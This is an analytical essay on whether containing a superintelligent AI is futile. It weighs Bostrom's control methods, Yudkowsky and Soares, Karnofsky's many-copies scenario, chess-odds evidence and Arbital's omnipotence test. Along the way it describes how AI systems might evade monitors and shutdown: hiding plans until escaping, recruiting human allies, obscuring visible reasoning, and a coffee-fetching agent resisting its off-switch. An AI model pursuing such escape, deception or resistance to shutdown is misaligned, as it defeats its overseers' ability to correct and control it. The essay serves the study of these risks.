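# Whether AI containment is futile, and whether that claim assumes an all-powerful system

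## What containment means and what the question asks

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an artificial intelligence system can access or do, regardless of what the system is disposed to do. Simple forms include keeping a computer off the internet, letting a program read a company's files but not alter them, running a monitor that halts the program when its behaviour exceeds a set limit, and having someone ready to switch it off. These measures are attractive because they don't depend on the program being disposed to behave well.

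Most containment measures come from ordinary computer security, where they work fairly well. The dispute is whether they would also work on a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers hold that no barrier, monitor or off-switch would contain such a system. Critics reply that this assumes the system is all-powerful, and that people can govern a powerful but limited technology much as they govern reactors and aircraft.

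Motivation control, the counterpart to containment, shapes what a system is disposed to do rather than what it is able to do. For example, training a system to refuse harmful requests is motivation control, while leaving it no means of carrying them out is containment. "Alignment" usually refers to motivation control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made roughly this distinction in a January 2026 post covered in NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control* (2026). He uses "containment" to mean setting boundaries on a system, restricting its agency and enforcing the constraints, and "alignment" to mean getting the system to reflect human values. He thinks the industry has approached them in the wrong order, and that alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely".

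### Bostrom's list of methods

The usual classification of the options comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which shaped much of the later argument. Bostrom starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer wants an employee to act on the employer's wishes but cannot assume that the employee will. A developer faces the same problem with an AI system. Bostrom divides the remedies into "capability control", which is close to containment, and "motivation selection", which is another name for motivation control. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) condenses his classification into eight methods.

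| Class | Method | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confines the system physically, or limits the information that passes in and out |
| Capability control | Incentives | Makes the system depend on rewards that humans control |
| Capability control | Stunting | Runs the system on inferior hardware or gives it inferior data |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Sets triggers that shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous |
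| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Programs in ethical principles, such as Asimov's laws of robotics |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Teaches the system to behave within certain constraints |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Gives the system a procedure for choosing better moral rules |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Starts from a mind whose motives are already benign, such as a human one, and makes it smarter |

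Boxing a system limits its usefulness. A system sealed in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) and cut off from everyone does no harm, but it also does no useful work. People can't get answers from it without some exchange of information, and *Superintelligence 13*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group on the book, notes that small interactions are hard to eliminate. Stunting has a similar difficulty, because the developer must weaken the system enough to make it safe but still leave it worth running. A strong system may also infer a great deal from the little information it gets. Tripwires test a system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a boundary. Developers can add "honey pots", which are planted temptations that a badly disposed system would pursue.

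Incentives don't fit well among containment methods. A reward restrains a system only if the system wants it and expects people to deliver it, and Alfonseca and colleagues point out that a superintelligence might not trust humans to do so. The method therefore depends on the system's dispositions, which containment as defined above is not supposed to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a clearer distinction in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. He separates "restricting rogue options" (removing the ways a system could successfully act against its overseers, or making them less likely to succeed) from other ways of shaping its incentives, such as making cooperation more rewarding. Containment corresponds to restricting rogue options.

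Carlsmith also points out that a system's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment. That environment extends well past the laboratory, which the picture of a box tends to hide. Better internal security at an AI company restricts what a system can do, but so does international coordination that would limit the damage after an escape. Containment can therefore consist partly of making infrastructure, weapons and institutions harder for any attacker to attack.

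Methods can be combined, and they don't have to work forever. According to the reading group's *Superintelligence 14*, Bostrom thinks the question is which set of methods suits the situation. *Superintelligence 13* observes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that someone less careful may meanwhile build an unconstrained one. It allows, though, that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled system might be useful enough to help people reach a more stable position. Carlsmith also denies that restriction is all or nothing, because a barrier that a system could sometimes beat still affects how attractive an attempt looks. "Containment is futile" can therefore mean that no barrier is perfect, or that no barrier is worth having. The second claim is far stronger, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

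### Intelligence, capability and power

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "intelligence" to mean capability and power as well. For example, a brilliant accountant on her first day at a large firm has intelligence, which is a general aptitude for reasoning and learning. Her capability is what she can do when given a task and the means to carry it out, and it includes moving money through the firm's accounts so that the books balance. But she has almost no power, because the bank will not accept her signature, while a director of no great talent at the same firm can transfer ten million pounds.

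Power in this sense is the ability to change the world, and it depends on access and resources as well as capability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their whole case for control on the distinction between capability and power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, had earlier complained that Bostrom's book assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

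The accountant example also shows why the distinction between capability and power does not settle the matter. She might talk the director into signing, or notice that the bank never checks transfers below a certain size. Capability can sometimes be used to gain power. How often this happens, and against what resistance, is a factual question that cannot be answered by defining "superintelligence".

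### The dilemma

Two more definitions are needed to state the argument. An all-powerful system can bring about any outcome it selects, so that no external measure can stop it. A merely powerful system may exceed humans in many respects, but physics, computation, resources and opposition still bind it. Set out as premises, the critics' argument is this:

1. A superintelligence would be either all-powerful or merely powerful.
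2. If it is all-powerful, no external measure can stop it, and containment is futile.
3. If it is merely powerful, conventional safety engineering is enough to govern it.
4. No machine is all-powerful.
5. So conventional safety engineering is enough.

Conventional safety engineering here means the hazard analysis, redundancy, fail-safes, testing and licensing that engineers and regulators apply to reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. The third premise has had defenders since the book was published. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who calls the matter "an engineering problem" and says that if people dislike what AI systems decide, they will change the algorithms. It also quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who wondered whether Bostrom had thought hard enough about pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. A September 2026 opinion piece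 in Live Science, *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, similarly argues that interrupting the supply of electricity, chips and cooling would "in most scenarios" stop the "supposedly omnipotent machine".

Premise 2 is true by definition and premise 4 is hard to dispute. The argument is weak because premises 1 and 3 are hard to defend under the same meaning of "merely powerful." If the term covers every system with any limits, premise 1 is safe, but premise 3 becomes a strong claim about a very wide range of systems. If it covers only systems limited enough not to exceed the abilities of the people guarding them, premise 3 is plausible, but premise 1 omits systems that have limits and still exceed their guards.

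Such a system does not have to be all-powerful, just as an embezzler only has to understand the books better than the auditors do. Carlsmith calls the danger "superhuman strategies", meaning routes to power that humans either could not have thought of in advance or cannot recognise as a problem while a system is pursuing them. Modest limits on the overseers can also let a harmful plan through. Suppose that overseers check a random tenth of a system's actions, that any check would expose a harmful one, and that a harmful plan takes three actions. Even if the system is not clever, the plan escapes every check with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent.

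If the overseers check half the actions, though, the same plan gets through only one time in eight. The outcome depends on the capability gap, which is how far a system exceeds those who guard against it, counting the tools the guards use. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, an online reply to one of the critics, has a section headed "Better Than Us Is Enough". That is right as an objection to premise 1 but too hasty as a general rule. An accountant cleverer than every auditor still cannot empty an account that requires two signatures unless she can get the second one. Carlsmith himself thinks that controlling a system's environment could in principle block even a superintelligence, though he expects the guards to need superhuman help from AI systems they have reason to trust.

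### Three ways to presuppose an all-powerful system

The charge that the futility claim "assumes an all-powerful system" can mean several things, and a reply to one version often misses the others.

A writer might assume an all-powerful system by predicting that a machine able to do anything will exist. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, read Bostrom this way, as predicting "an almost omnipotent superintelligence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom says neither that intelligence can be infinite nor that it can produce omnipotence. The legal philosopher John Danaher discusses Bostrom's view in a commentary on his book for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. He explains that Bostrom wants controls in place before a system becomes superintelligent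 because afterwards it might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all opposition combined, and might be impossible to constrain. The misreading is understandable, since such a system would seem almost omnipotent to those it defeated. But Bostrom's claim is about the system's strength relative to everyone else's, and it could be true of a system with many limits.

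Someone can also use omnipotence as a design standard without predicting that any system will be omnipotent. *Omni Test*, an entry on an AI alignment forum, proposes that developers treat it as a bug if their system would do harm on suddenly becoming all-knowing and all-powerful. Similarly, a structural engineer might check a bridge against a load that nobody expects it to carry. Pointing out that no machine could really be omnipotent is therefore no objection to this use.

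The remaining possibility is that a writer never asserts omnipotence but needs it as an unstated premise for some step of the argument. This is the most important accusation, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes it. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he says that many people in AI safety assume a superintelligence could "do anything", then concedes that most are too smart to say so literally. He objects to their hand-waving when asked how the machine would manage some feat, since they answer that of course it could, being superintelligent. People who share neither his politics nor his optimism make this complaint too. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on how physical law limits even an arbitrarily capable mind, also remarks that writers often assume "practically unbounded" power without saying so.

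It is hard to prove that an argument relies on an unstated premise, but a fair test is to replace "superintelligence" with a system that has a stated amount of computing power, stated access and active opponents, and see whether each step still follows. If a step fails, Ball has a point. The critics' reasoning should be tested too, because "it has limits, so we can manage it" also assumes, without saying so, that the limits are ones that help the people managing the system.

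Until recently the question concerned hypothetical machines. By the autumn of 2026 AI systems from several laboratories had mounted cyberattacks on outside organisations without anyone intending it, and Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* argued that people were losing some of their ability to control even the "less-than-omnipotent" systems they already had. One reason it gives is that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can fill the written reasoning that overseers read with unrelated text and still answer correctly. That ability does not show that the model will hide its thinking unprompted in any given case. Forecasts had also grown bolder. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", a post that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* connects with an Anthropic mathematician's still unverified claim to have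 proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's Claude model. The Live Science piece is much more sceptical, holding that current models still fail at consistent reasoning and long-term planning. Yet its author worries most about these incomplete systems pursuing narrow objectives with access to critical infrastructure. For such systems, the practical question is what people choose to connect them to.

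## The argument that containment is futile

Writers who call containment futile make at least four different arguments. One is based on a system's superior skill, another on the number of systems people might run, and a third on the chance that a barrier fails if people rely on it for long enough. A fourth is that safety measures only postpone a failure until it is worse. The objection that containment is futile only against an all-powerful system applies to some of these arguments more than others.

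### Superior skill

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the answers to objections they published online with it. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* they discuss Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A human opponent can't predict its moves, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but can easily predict that it will win. They expect the same of a superintelligence acting in the world, with its steps becoming harder to predict and its success easier to predict as it gets smarter.

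If the analogy holds, nobody should expect to be able to explain how the machine would manage some feat, which answers Ball's complaint that people never explain it. The analogy also requires the system to pursue an outcome, as a chess program pursues a win. Lawfare's review of the book reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think training makes a system do this, because training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things.

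*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* concedes that developers could contain such a system by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Like the Faraday cage, this would be "safe, but useless". If the system may instead talk to one person, Alice, who hopes to get new technology from it, she will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, and the system can then act in the world through her. The paper concludes that anyone who lets the system affect the world enough to be useful gives up the safety of containment.

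The concession that concrete would hold the system matters, because it would not hold an all-powerful one. But the conclusion about Alice is too general. She gives the system a great deal of influence if she builds a machine she can't understand, but much less if she asks for a mathematical proof and runs it through a small checking program. The argument is strongest for tasks whose results people can't verify. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that these are the tasks people want a superintelligence for. They may be right, but that is a claim about what people will ask for.

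In the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that switching off a superintelligence won't work because it "will already have thought of that possibility and taken steps to prevent it". He adds that people can no more do this than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. His argument combines two claims, that the system will foresee being switched off and that it will be able to prevent it. A prisoner who has thought about the wall still needs a way over it. The system likewise needs some means of preventing the switch-off, and a reader who takes those means for granted has assumed something close to omnipotence.

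Yudkowsky and Soares fill part of this gap in *Can we just pull the plug?*. They expect a smart system to hide its plans until it can run somewhere its operators don't control, and they doubt that the operators would notice in time. They also point out that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. These are reasons to expect an off-switch to fail, but they depend heavily on computer security being weak and owners being slow to act, and people could in principle change both.

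### Chess with unequal pieces

Chess ratings make the analogy with Stockfish more exact. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 it is about 0.99. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, a rating of 2,853 and Stockfish 14 an estimated 3,549, which implies an expected score of about 0.98 for the program. (titotal adds that such estimates are crude when the difference in skill is very large.)

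This assumes that both players start with the same pieces. Containment aims to make the system start with fewer, so games at odds are more useful evidence. In these games, the stronger side gives up material before the first move.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum essay, uses a chess example to argue that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence." It estimates the chess program AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. On these estimates, losing a queen should lower AlphaZero's rating by some 2,000 points to about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 "should reliably crush" it.

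The conclusion is right, but the estimate of the handicap looks badly wrong. In early 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive online games against Leela, an open-source chess program. Leela played without its queen, and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, which were played at about three minutes a player, mostly against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed three minutes plus a second for each move. In more than 400 further games at that speed, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, after a losing record on his first day. The next best challenger lost by 32 to 25.

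Kaufman estimates Leela's performance in the slower games at about 2,580 on the international blitz scale. The forum essay's arithmetic, with three pawns added back for the opponent's missing knight, gives a 3,500-rated program a rating of about 2,100. The comparison is rough because the essay was not about blitz in particular, but an error of nearly 500 points is large. Leela often steered towards blocked positions in which its opponent could not see how to win without returning material, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

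The stronger player won despite a very large handicap. But the games also show what helps the weaker side, and some of that applies to containment.

Extra thinking time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports games in which Leela started without one of its knights. With about a minute per player, it won 178 games, drew two and lost none against opponents with an average rating of 2,560. It performed at about 2,700 on the international scale with three to five minutes per player, and at about 2,630 in longer games. An overseer who has two seconds to approve each action is in a similar position to Leela's opponents in the one-minute games.

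It also helps to leave the program with few moves. One respondent to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects results at many handicaps, had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess. This player lost several games in which Leela started without its queen, then stopped trying. When Leela instead started without its bishops and knights, the same player beat it after about nine attempts. By exchanging pieces, the player could leave Leela with so few possible moves that it was practical to check each one, which made Leela's superhuman search much less useful. This suggests that removing a given number of a system's options does more for containment if people can then inspect all those that remain.

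The guards may also need only the equivalent of a draw. Kaufman notes that his challengers found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually allow a repetition of moves while it was still far behind. Draws did not help them win the prize, but someone guarding a system only has to keep it where it is, so the prize results probably understate how well a strong human could do at that narrower task.

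The results may also overstate a contained system's chances. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that casual games may make the program look stronger than it is, since people who start winning move on to something harder while people who lose keep trying. More importantly, Leela's developers trained versions of it to play at odds against programs that imitate humans, and their changes over about a year added hundreds of rating points. A contained system might have no such practice. The same post quotes researchers who argue that an AI system trying to get past its overseers would know little about their countermeasures and couldn't rehearse, since one failed attempt might expose it.

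Chess also has fixed rules. However clever Leela is, it can gain a second queen only by promoting a pawn, and its opponent can't add a rook halfway through. Outside chess, both sides can change what resources they have. Whether this favours the system or the guards depends on who controls those resources, which we can't learn from chess results.

### Problems without a clever solution

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts much more about the machine's abilities than most critics do, but still rejects the conclusion. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he says he wouldn't be worried even if someone built a system a hundred times smarter than people in every domain where people solve problems. He thinks believers in a takeover treat the system like the hero of a television series, who can always think of a way out because the scriptwriters have provided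 one. He argues that many real problems have no clever shortcut for a smarter mind to find.

Hoel gives examples in which skill stops mattering. Anyone could beat a superintelligence at chess if it had only a king and pawns. Another example is StarCraft, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. He thinks great human players with a 30-second head start would probably beat a superintelligence consistently, because thinking faster would not speed up its side of the game. He considers a lone agent trying to conquer the world to be in a far worse position, like a StarCraft player who starts with a single unit on a map already covered by the opponent's bases. He asks how it could win "if it can't even predict the weather for next week".

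Some handicaps are surely too big for any amount of skill to overcome. *The Power of Intelligence* makes a related point, that some tasks have a "low ceiling" because even a superintelligence would do them badly. But Hoel's chess example takes away a queen, two rooks, two bishops and two knights, about 31 points of material on the usual count. Most people would have expected the loss of the queen alone, worth 9 points, to be decisive as well, but against most masters at blitz it wasn't. The intuition that brute advantages win is reliable for extreme handicaps but poor for intermediate ones, and a useful contained system would probably have an intermediate handicap.

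The weather is a weaker example because, as one reader replied to Hoel, nobody needs a forecast for a plan that works in any weather. Another reader doubted that the system would start with a single unit, since people might willingly hand over more and more decisions until they depended on it. That reply seems more serious to me because it challenges the starting position without disputing Hoel's point about skill.

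### Large numbers

Hoel's argument is about a single agent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky summarises the usual case about superintelligence, then sets it aside, arguing that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were a great many of them.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, and his estimate depends on that difference. He imagines that around 2036 someone trains a system able to do whatever a human can do working remotely from a computer. Using a published set of cost estimates, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies earn money, their owners can rent more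 hardware to run more of them.

This argument doesn't require any single system to be more capable than a person, but it does require the copies to act together. Karnofsky says he is assuming this, and asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow them. He is asking whether such an attempt could succeed, and leaves the question of why one would happen to other essays. His reply to people who expect rival companies' systems to keep one another in check depends on the same assumption. A balance among the companies is no protection if their systems would rather side with each other than with their owners. But if the systems wouldn't side with each other, several hundred million copies would be no more united than several hundred million people are.

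The other doubtful step concerns shutdown, since the copies run on servers that people can turn off. Karnofsky thinks that a large population of AI systems "would likely be able to find some way" to protect itself, for example by recruiting human allies to rent property and machines. Without examples, this claim would be open to Ball's complaint about hand-waving. The examples give it more substance, but they describe what might work and give little indication of how often it would.

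A company decides how many copies of an AI system to run and what to connect them to, so Karnofsky's argument is strongest against containment that restricts each copy and ignores the total. A human guard can hope to understand a human-level system, but nobody could employ enough guards to watch several hundred million of them. The guards would need help from other AI systems, and those might be copies of the system being guarded.

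### Repeated exposure

A barrier that almost always holds may still fail eventually. If the chance of failure in a year is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the chance of a breach is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over 50 years is about 39 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, it is about 5 per cent. The risk also accumulates across tasks. If a company gives a system a million tasks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious breach, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

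The formula applies even to a mediocre program and a tired technician, so it doesn't require a superintelligence. But it gives only the probability of a failure, and failures range from an embarrassing leak to the end of civilisation. Anyone who concludes that containment leads to disaster must also show that people can't recover from the failures in question.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same. If engineers halve the yearly chance every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total never reaches 2 per cent. If *p* falls too slowly, the total still approaches certainty. And if *p* rises because the systems improve faster than the safeguards, 39 per cent is too low.

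People may not know what *p* is. Suppose a barrier has an even chance of being sound, in which case it never fails, and an even chance of having a flaw that makes it fail in 2 per cent of years. The chance of failure in the first year is 1 per cent. Over 50 years it is about 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for a fixed annual risk of 1 per cent, and it can never exceed 50 per cent. Each year without a failure is some evidence that the barrier is sound.

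The chance that a system escapes also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of getting the system caught and permanently shut down, and that otherwise it can try again. Its chance of ever escaping is 1/(1 + 20), or just under 5 per cent, even with unlimited attempts. The overall risk is higher if the developers replace a system they have shut down with a similar one, which can then make its own attempts.

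### Postponing a worse failure

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, draw a more surprising conclusion, that under certain assumptions safety measures are worse than useless. They imagine someone watching a rock climber who is bound to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall now will break a few bones and a fall from higher up may kill her. They think that AI safety may be like the chalk. The argument runs as follows:

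1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected level of power at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So people shouldn't adopt the safety measures.

They define a failure as something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If the damage from such an event doubles every year, a measure that postpones it from year three to year six makes it eight times as bad. They don't extend this argument to checklists for aircraft maintenance or sterile surgical instruments, because those precautions don't obviously make the thing they protect against more dangerous.

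Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. People who favour mitigation reject the second and propose limiting the damage when a failure occurs. "Holists" object to judging everything by the first failure. They may think that people will learn from it, that the benefits of AI outweigh it, or that smaller disasters are worth preventing even if a large one is coming.

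They raise three difficulties for the optimists. Safety measures depend on fallible people, rules and devices, which realistically limits how reliable they can be. Near-perfect safety also takes fine control, while damage does not, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is much harder than hitting the board. And even if AI helps safety keep pace with danger on average, danger will sometimes outpace safety, and the later this happens, the more harm it will do. They think the same difficulties limit mitigation, though they allow that a measure that both prevents falls and softens them, such as handles fixed to the rock, could be a great idea.

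The first premise is much stronger than it looks. Suppose failure is certain without a safety measure and does 10 units of damage. With the measure, failure does 15 units of damage but is half as likely, so the expected damage falls from 10 to 7.5. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a small chance of avoiding catastrophe may not be worth it when the potential damage grows faster than people's ability to aim for a good outcome. That may be true of a small chance, but then the argument depends on how small the chance is.

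Their focus on the first failure is also a weakness, as one of their own examples shows. A terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much larger, because the town is now attacked first, but obviously you should still save the village. They accept this and reply that AI is different, because nobody can be sure the later disasters will come, and because an early one might prompt people to prevent the rest. But that reply is hard to reconcile with their first premise, that a failure is certain.

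The third premise fits some kinds of containment better than others. A monitor that makes an AI product safe enough to sell may well encourage the company to build a more capable system. A limit on a system's computing power or access postpones failure partly by keeping systems from becoming more capable, and the argument is no reason to oppose such a limit.

### What "all-powerful" adds

The accusation that opponents rely on magic has sometimes been fair. In 2015 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore published an essay against the idea that a superintelligence told to make people happy might force them all onto dopamine drips. A commenter suggested that the superintelligence wouldn't need force, because it could talk people into wanting the drips. Loosemore replied that this was guesswork. The commenter answered that the debate was about a system that is "essentially all powerful".

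Loosemore called this an appeal to magic, or to God. If the system can do anything, he asked, why not order it to travel back in time and make sure its own motives were designed perfectly? The commenter replied that time travel might be impossible. Loosemore pointed out that his opponent was assuming unlimited power only when it helped the argument. I think he was right, because the argument depended on the system having an unlimited power to persuade, and nobody had given a reason to believe it would.

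Others in the same discussion put the argument better. One agreed that "all-powerful" was poor terminology and proposed that the system might predict human responses unusually well. Another suggested describing it as able to exploit people's technology and psychology in ways they couldn't guess. These claims about a capability gap may be false, but evidence can count for or against them. They aren't refuted just because the feats sound like magic. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly guessed that a photograph of nothing but blue sky came from Indonesia. Most people would have called that impossible, although many other things that sound impossible really are.

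An argument can also assume omnipotence through its definition of intelligence. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever allows something to choose what happens, even against active opposition. On that definition, a system more intelligent than humanity wins automatically, and no evidence could count against this, even though the paper says the danger is not an "AI God" but a system slightly and consistently better than people at making decisions. Its main illustration, a video game in which each 1,500 rating points triple the odds of winning, also doesn't show that a slight advantage is enough. A player 1,500 points ahead still loses one game in four, and the odds of 6,561 to 1 that the paper mentions require a lead of 12,000 points.

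The power that the futility claim must assume therefore depends on how much the claim is meant to prove. A more skilled system will defeat a particular arrangement if the capability gap is large enough to overcome the handicap that the arrangement imposes. To defeat every arrangement, the system would have to overcome any handicap, which would make it effectively all-powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares stop short of this when they concede that the concrete would work, and Carlsmith's hope of stopping a superintelligent agent by controlling its environment depends on finding something less drastic that still works. Karnofsky's argument does not require a gap between one system and one person, but it does require the systems to act together, with more numbers and resources than people can counter. Predicting a failure from repeated exposure requires no gap at all, though predicting a catastrophe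 requires something more. Cappelen and colleagues must assume that the expected damage grows with the system's power. They come closest to assuming omnipotence in their reply to the optimists, where they consider harm with no inherent limit and conclude that safety would then have to be arbitrarily close to perfect.

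## The omnipotence test and the impossibility proofs

Most arguments that containment is futile don't specify how powerful the system is, but two parts of the literature explicitly assume something unlimited. One is a design rule under which developers imagine that the system is omnipotent. The other is a mathematical proof in which the system has quite ordinary powers, but the program that checks it must handle an unlimited range of cases.

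### Imagining unlimited power

*Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which Yudkowsky and others last edited in 2016 on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, sets out the design standard mentioned earlier. Under this standard, developers should imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. A well-designed system would still cause no catastrophe, or at least fail safely.

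The standard is less absurd than it sounds because a system can meet it by failing safely, which means noticing that something very strange has happened and suspending itself. The system doesn't have to use unlimited power well, which Arbital accepts may be impossible.

The rationale comes from an example in which NASA's engineers find that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make its engines explode. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, they would conclude that the program handled some general case wrongly and that the planets had merely exposed the mistake. Similarly, if a system would do harm with unlimited power, its good behaviour today depends on a guess about what it can't find out or can't do. Arbital's contributors doubt that anyone can be very confident in such guesses about an advanced system.

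The omnipotence test changes some practical decisions. A plan to watch for unexpected gains in a system's power and press a pause button assumes that the programmers will have time to press it. A design that passes the test would detect its own new abilities and wait for the programmers to approve them. The test also favours lists of permitted plans over lists of forbidden ones, because a system restricted to permitted plans won't take new options, including harmful ones that nobody thought to forbid.

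The NASA example is persuasive for bugs that are easy to fix. Correcting the rocket's software would take some programming and have no drawbacks, but nobody yet knows how to build a capable agent that would pass the omnipotence test. Most people would probably fail it too. Firms employ accountants who might do terrible things with unlimited power, and rely on those accountants never having it.

The test is also hard to carry out. NASA can feed any planetary positions into its software, but a developer can't make a system omnipotent to see what happens. The developer could tell the system in a simulation that it is omnipotent, but the system might not believe this, so the result would be only weak evidence. The test is therefore mainly a way to review a design on paper, which works better for a system whose goals someone wrote down than for one whose behaviour emerged from training.

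### Why barriers come second

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives the broader rule behind the test, that a system and its operators should by design never come into conflict. If developers don't want a system to use the internet, they should first ask how to build one that wouldn't use a connection even if it had one, and then disconnect it anyway. Nuclear power stations similarly have a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but their operators still try to prevent a meltdown.

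The reasoning behind this treats an agent as a search for ways to reach a goal. If a system is searching for a way out and only the barrier stops it, its developers must have blocked every route the search might consider. But they can list only routes that people can think of, and the search may consider others, so it would be better if the system never searched for a way out.

In this report's terms, motivation control comes first and containment second. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes a "limited" system that would do nothing with a sudden internet connection because its programmers had not yet approved that domain. This is motivation control, even though it sounds like containment, because it works through the system's dispositions. Cutting the connection and putting the computers in a Faraday cage would be containment, which Arbital calls "opposition".

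No containment measure could pass the omnipotence test, since an omnipotent system gets past every barrier by definition. Applying the test to a whole safety plan would therefore "prove" that containment is futile without teaching us anything about a real system. Arbital's contributors avoid this mistake by telling developers to assume first that every barrier will fail, and to design a system that is safe regardless. Developers should then assume that this design has failed, and add barriers that would prevent total catastrophe if the system has "realistic amounts of power" and can't break the laws of physics. Arbital's *Niceness is the first line of defense* calls these barriers "backstops".

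Arbital calls how to implement the non-adversarial principle "a major open problem", and illustrates the difficulty with a shutdown button on a system built to fetch coffee. The system can't fetch coffee once it is off, so it has a reason to resist being shut down. If its designers make it value having a button, it will still prefer that nobody presses it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever the operators want to press it, it has a reason to influence what the operators want. If they make it want to shut down once the button is pressed, it may first set up another agent to fetch the coffee. Keeping the button out of its thinking is also difficult, because an accurate picture of the world includes the button.

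Until someone solves this problem, a company that runs a capable agent relies partly on barriers, regardless of its plan. The principle is a good reason not to be satisfied with barriers, but good barriers are more valuable while the problem remains unsolved.

### How large a gap is tolerable

A commenter on the omnipotence test, whom another commenter calls Paul, asked whether a system made of many parts, or a world with many AI systems, has to stay safe even if one part or AI becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thought that level of safety would be nice to have but very ambitious, and he didn't expect large differences in power to arise unnoticed. He anticipated the objection that if a design fails when the gap in power is large enough, we need a reason to believe the real gap will be small enough. He didn't find this compelling "when we can say relatively precisely what kind of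 differential is small enough".

The reply was that a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when part A gets much smarter than part B. It should detect when A is too far ahead, then limit A or suspend itself. But the system needs a threshold for "too far", which Paul thought people could supply. Both sides therefore depend on someone being able to measure the capability gap.

Cryptography shows what such a figure can look like. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows the encryption method and can intercept every message. They often assume that the attacker can also have messages of its own choosing encrypted. What they don't grant is unlimited computing power. If a secret key is 128 bits long and the attacker can make 2^80 guesses, its chance of finding the key by guessing is

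2^80 / 2^128 = 2^−48,

or about one in 280 trillion. If attackers become a thousand times faster, ten more bits restore roughly the same odds. (A few schemes, such as the one-time pad, need no limit on the attacker's computing power.)

The figure still means something even if the attacker is much cleverer than the designer. But it depends on no method being much faster than guessing. Cryptographers have good reason to believe this about their best ciphers, though they generally can't prove it. The figure also covers only the attacks in the model, so it doesn't cover someone who gets the key without breaking the cipher, such as by reading it off a note on a desk.

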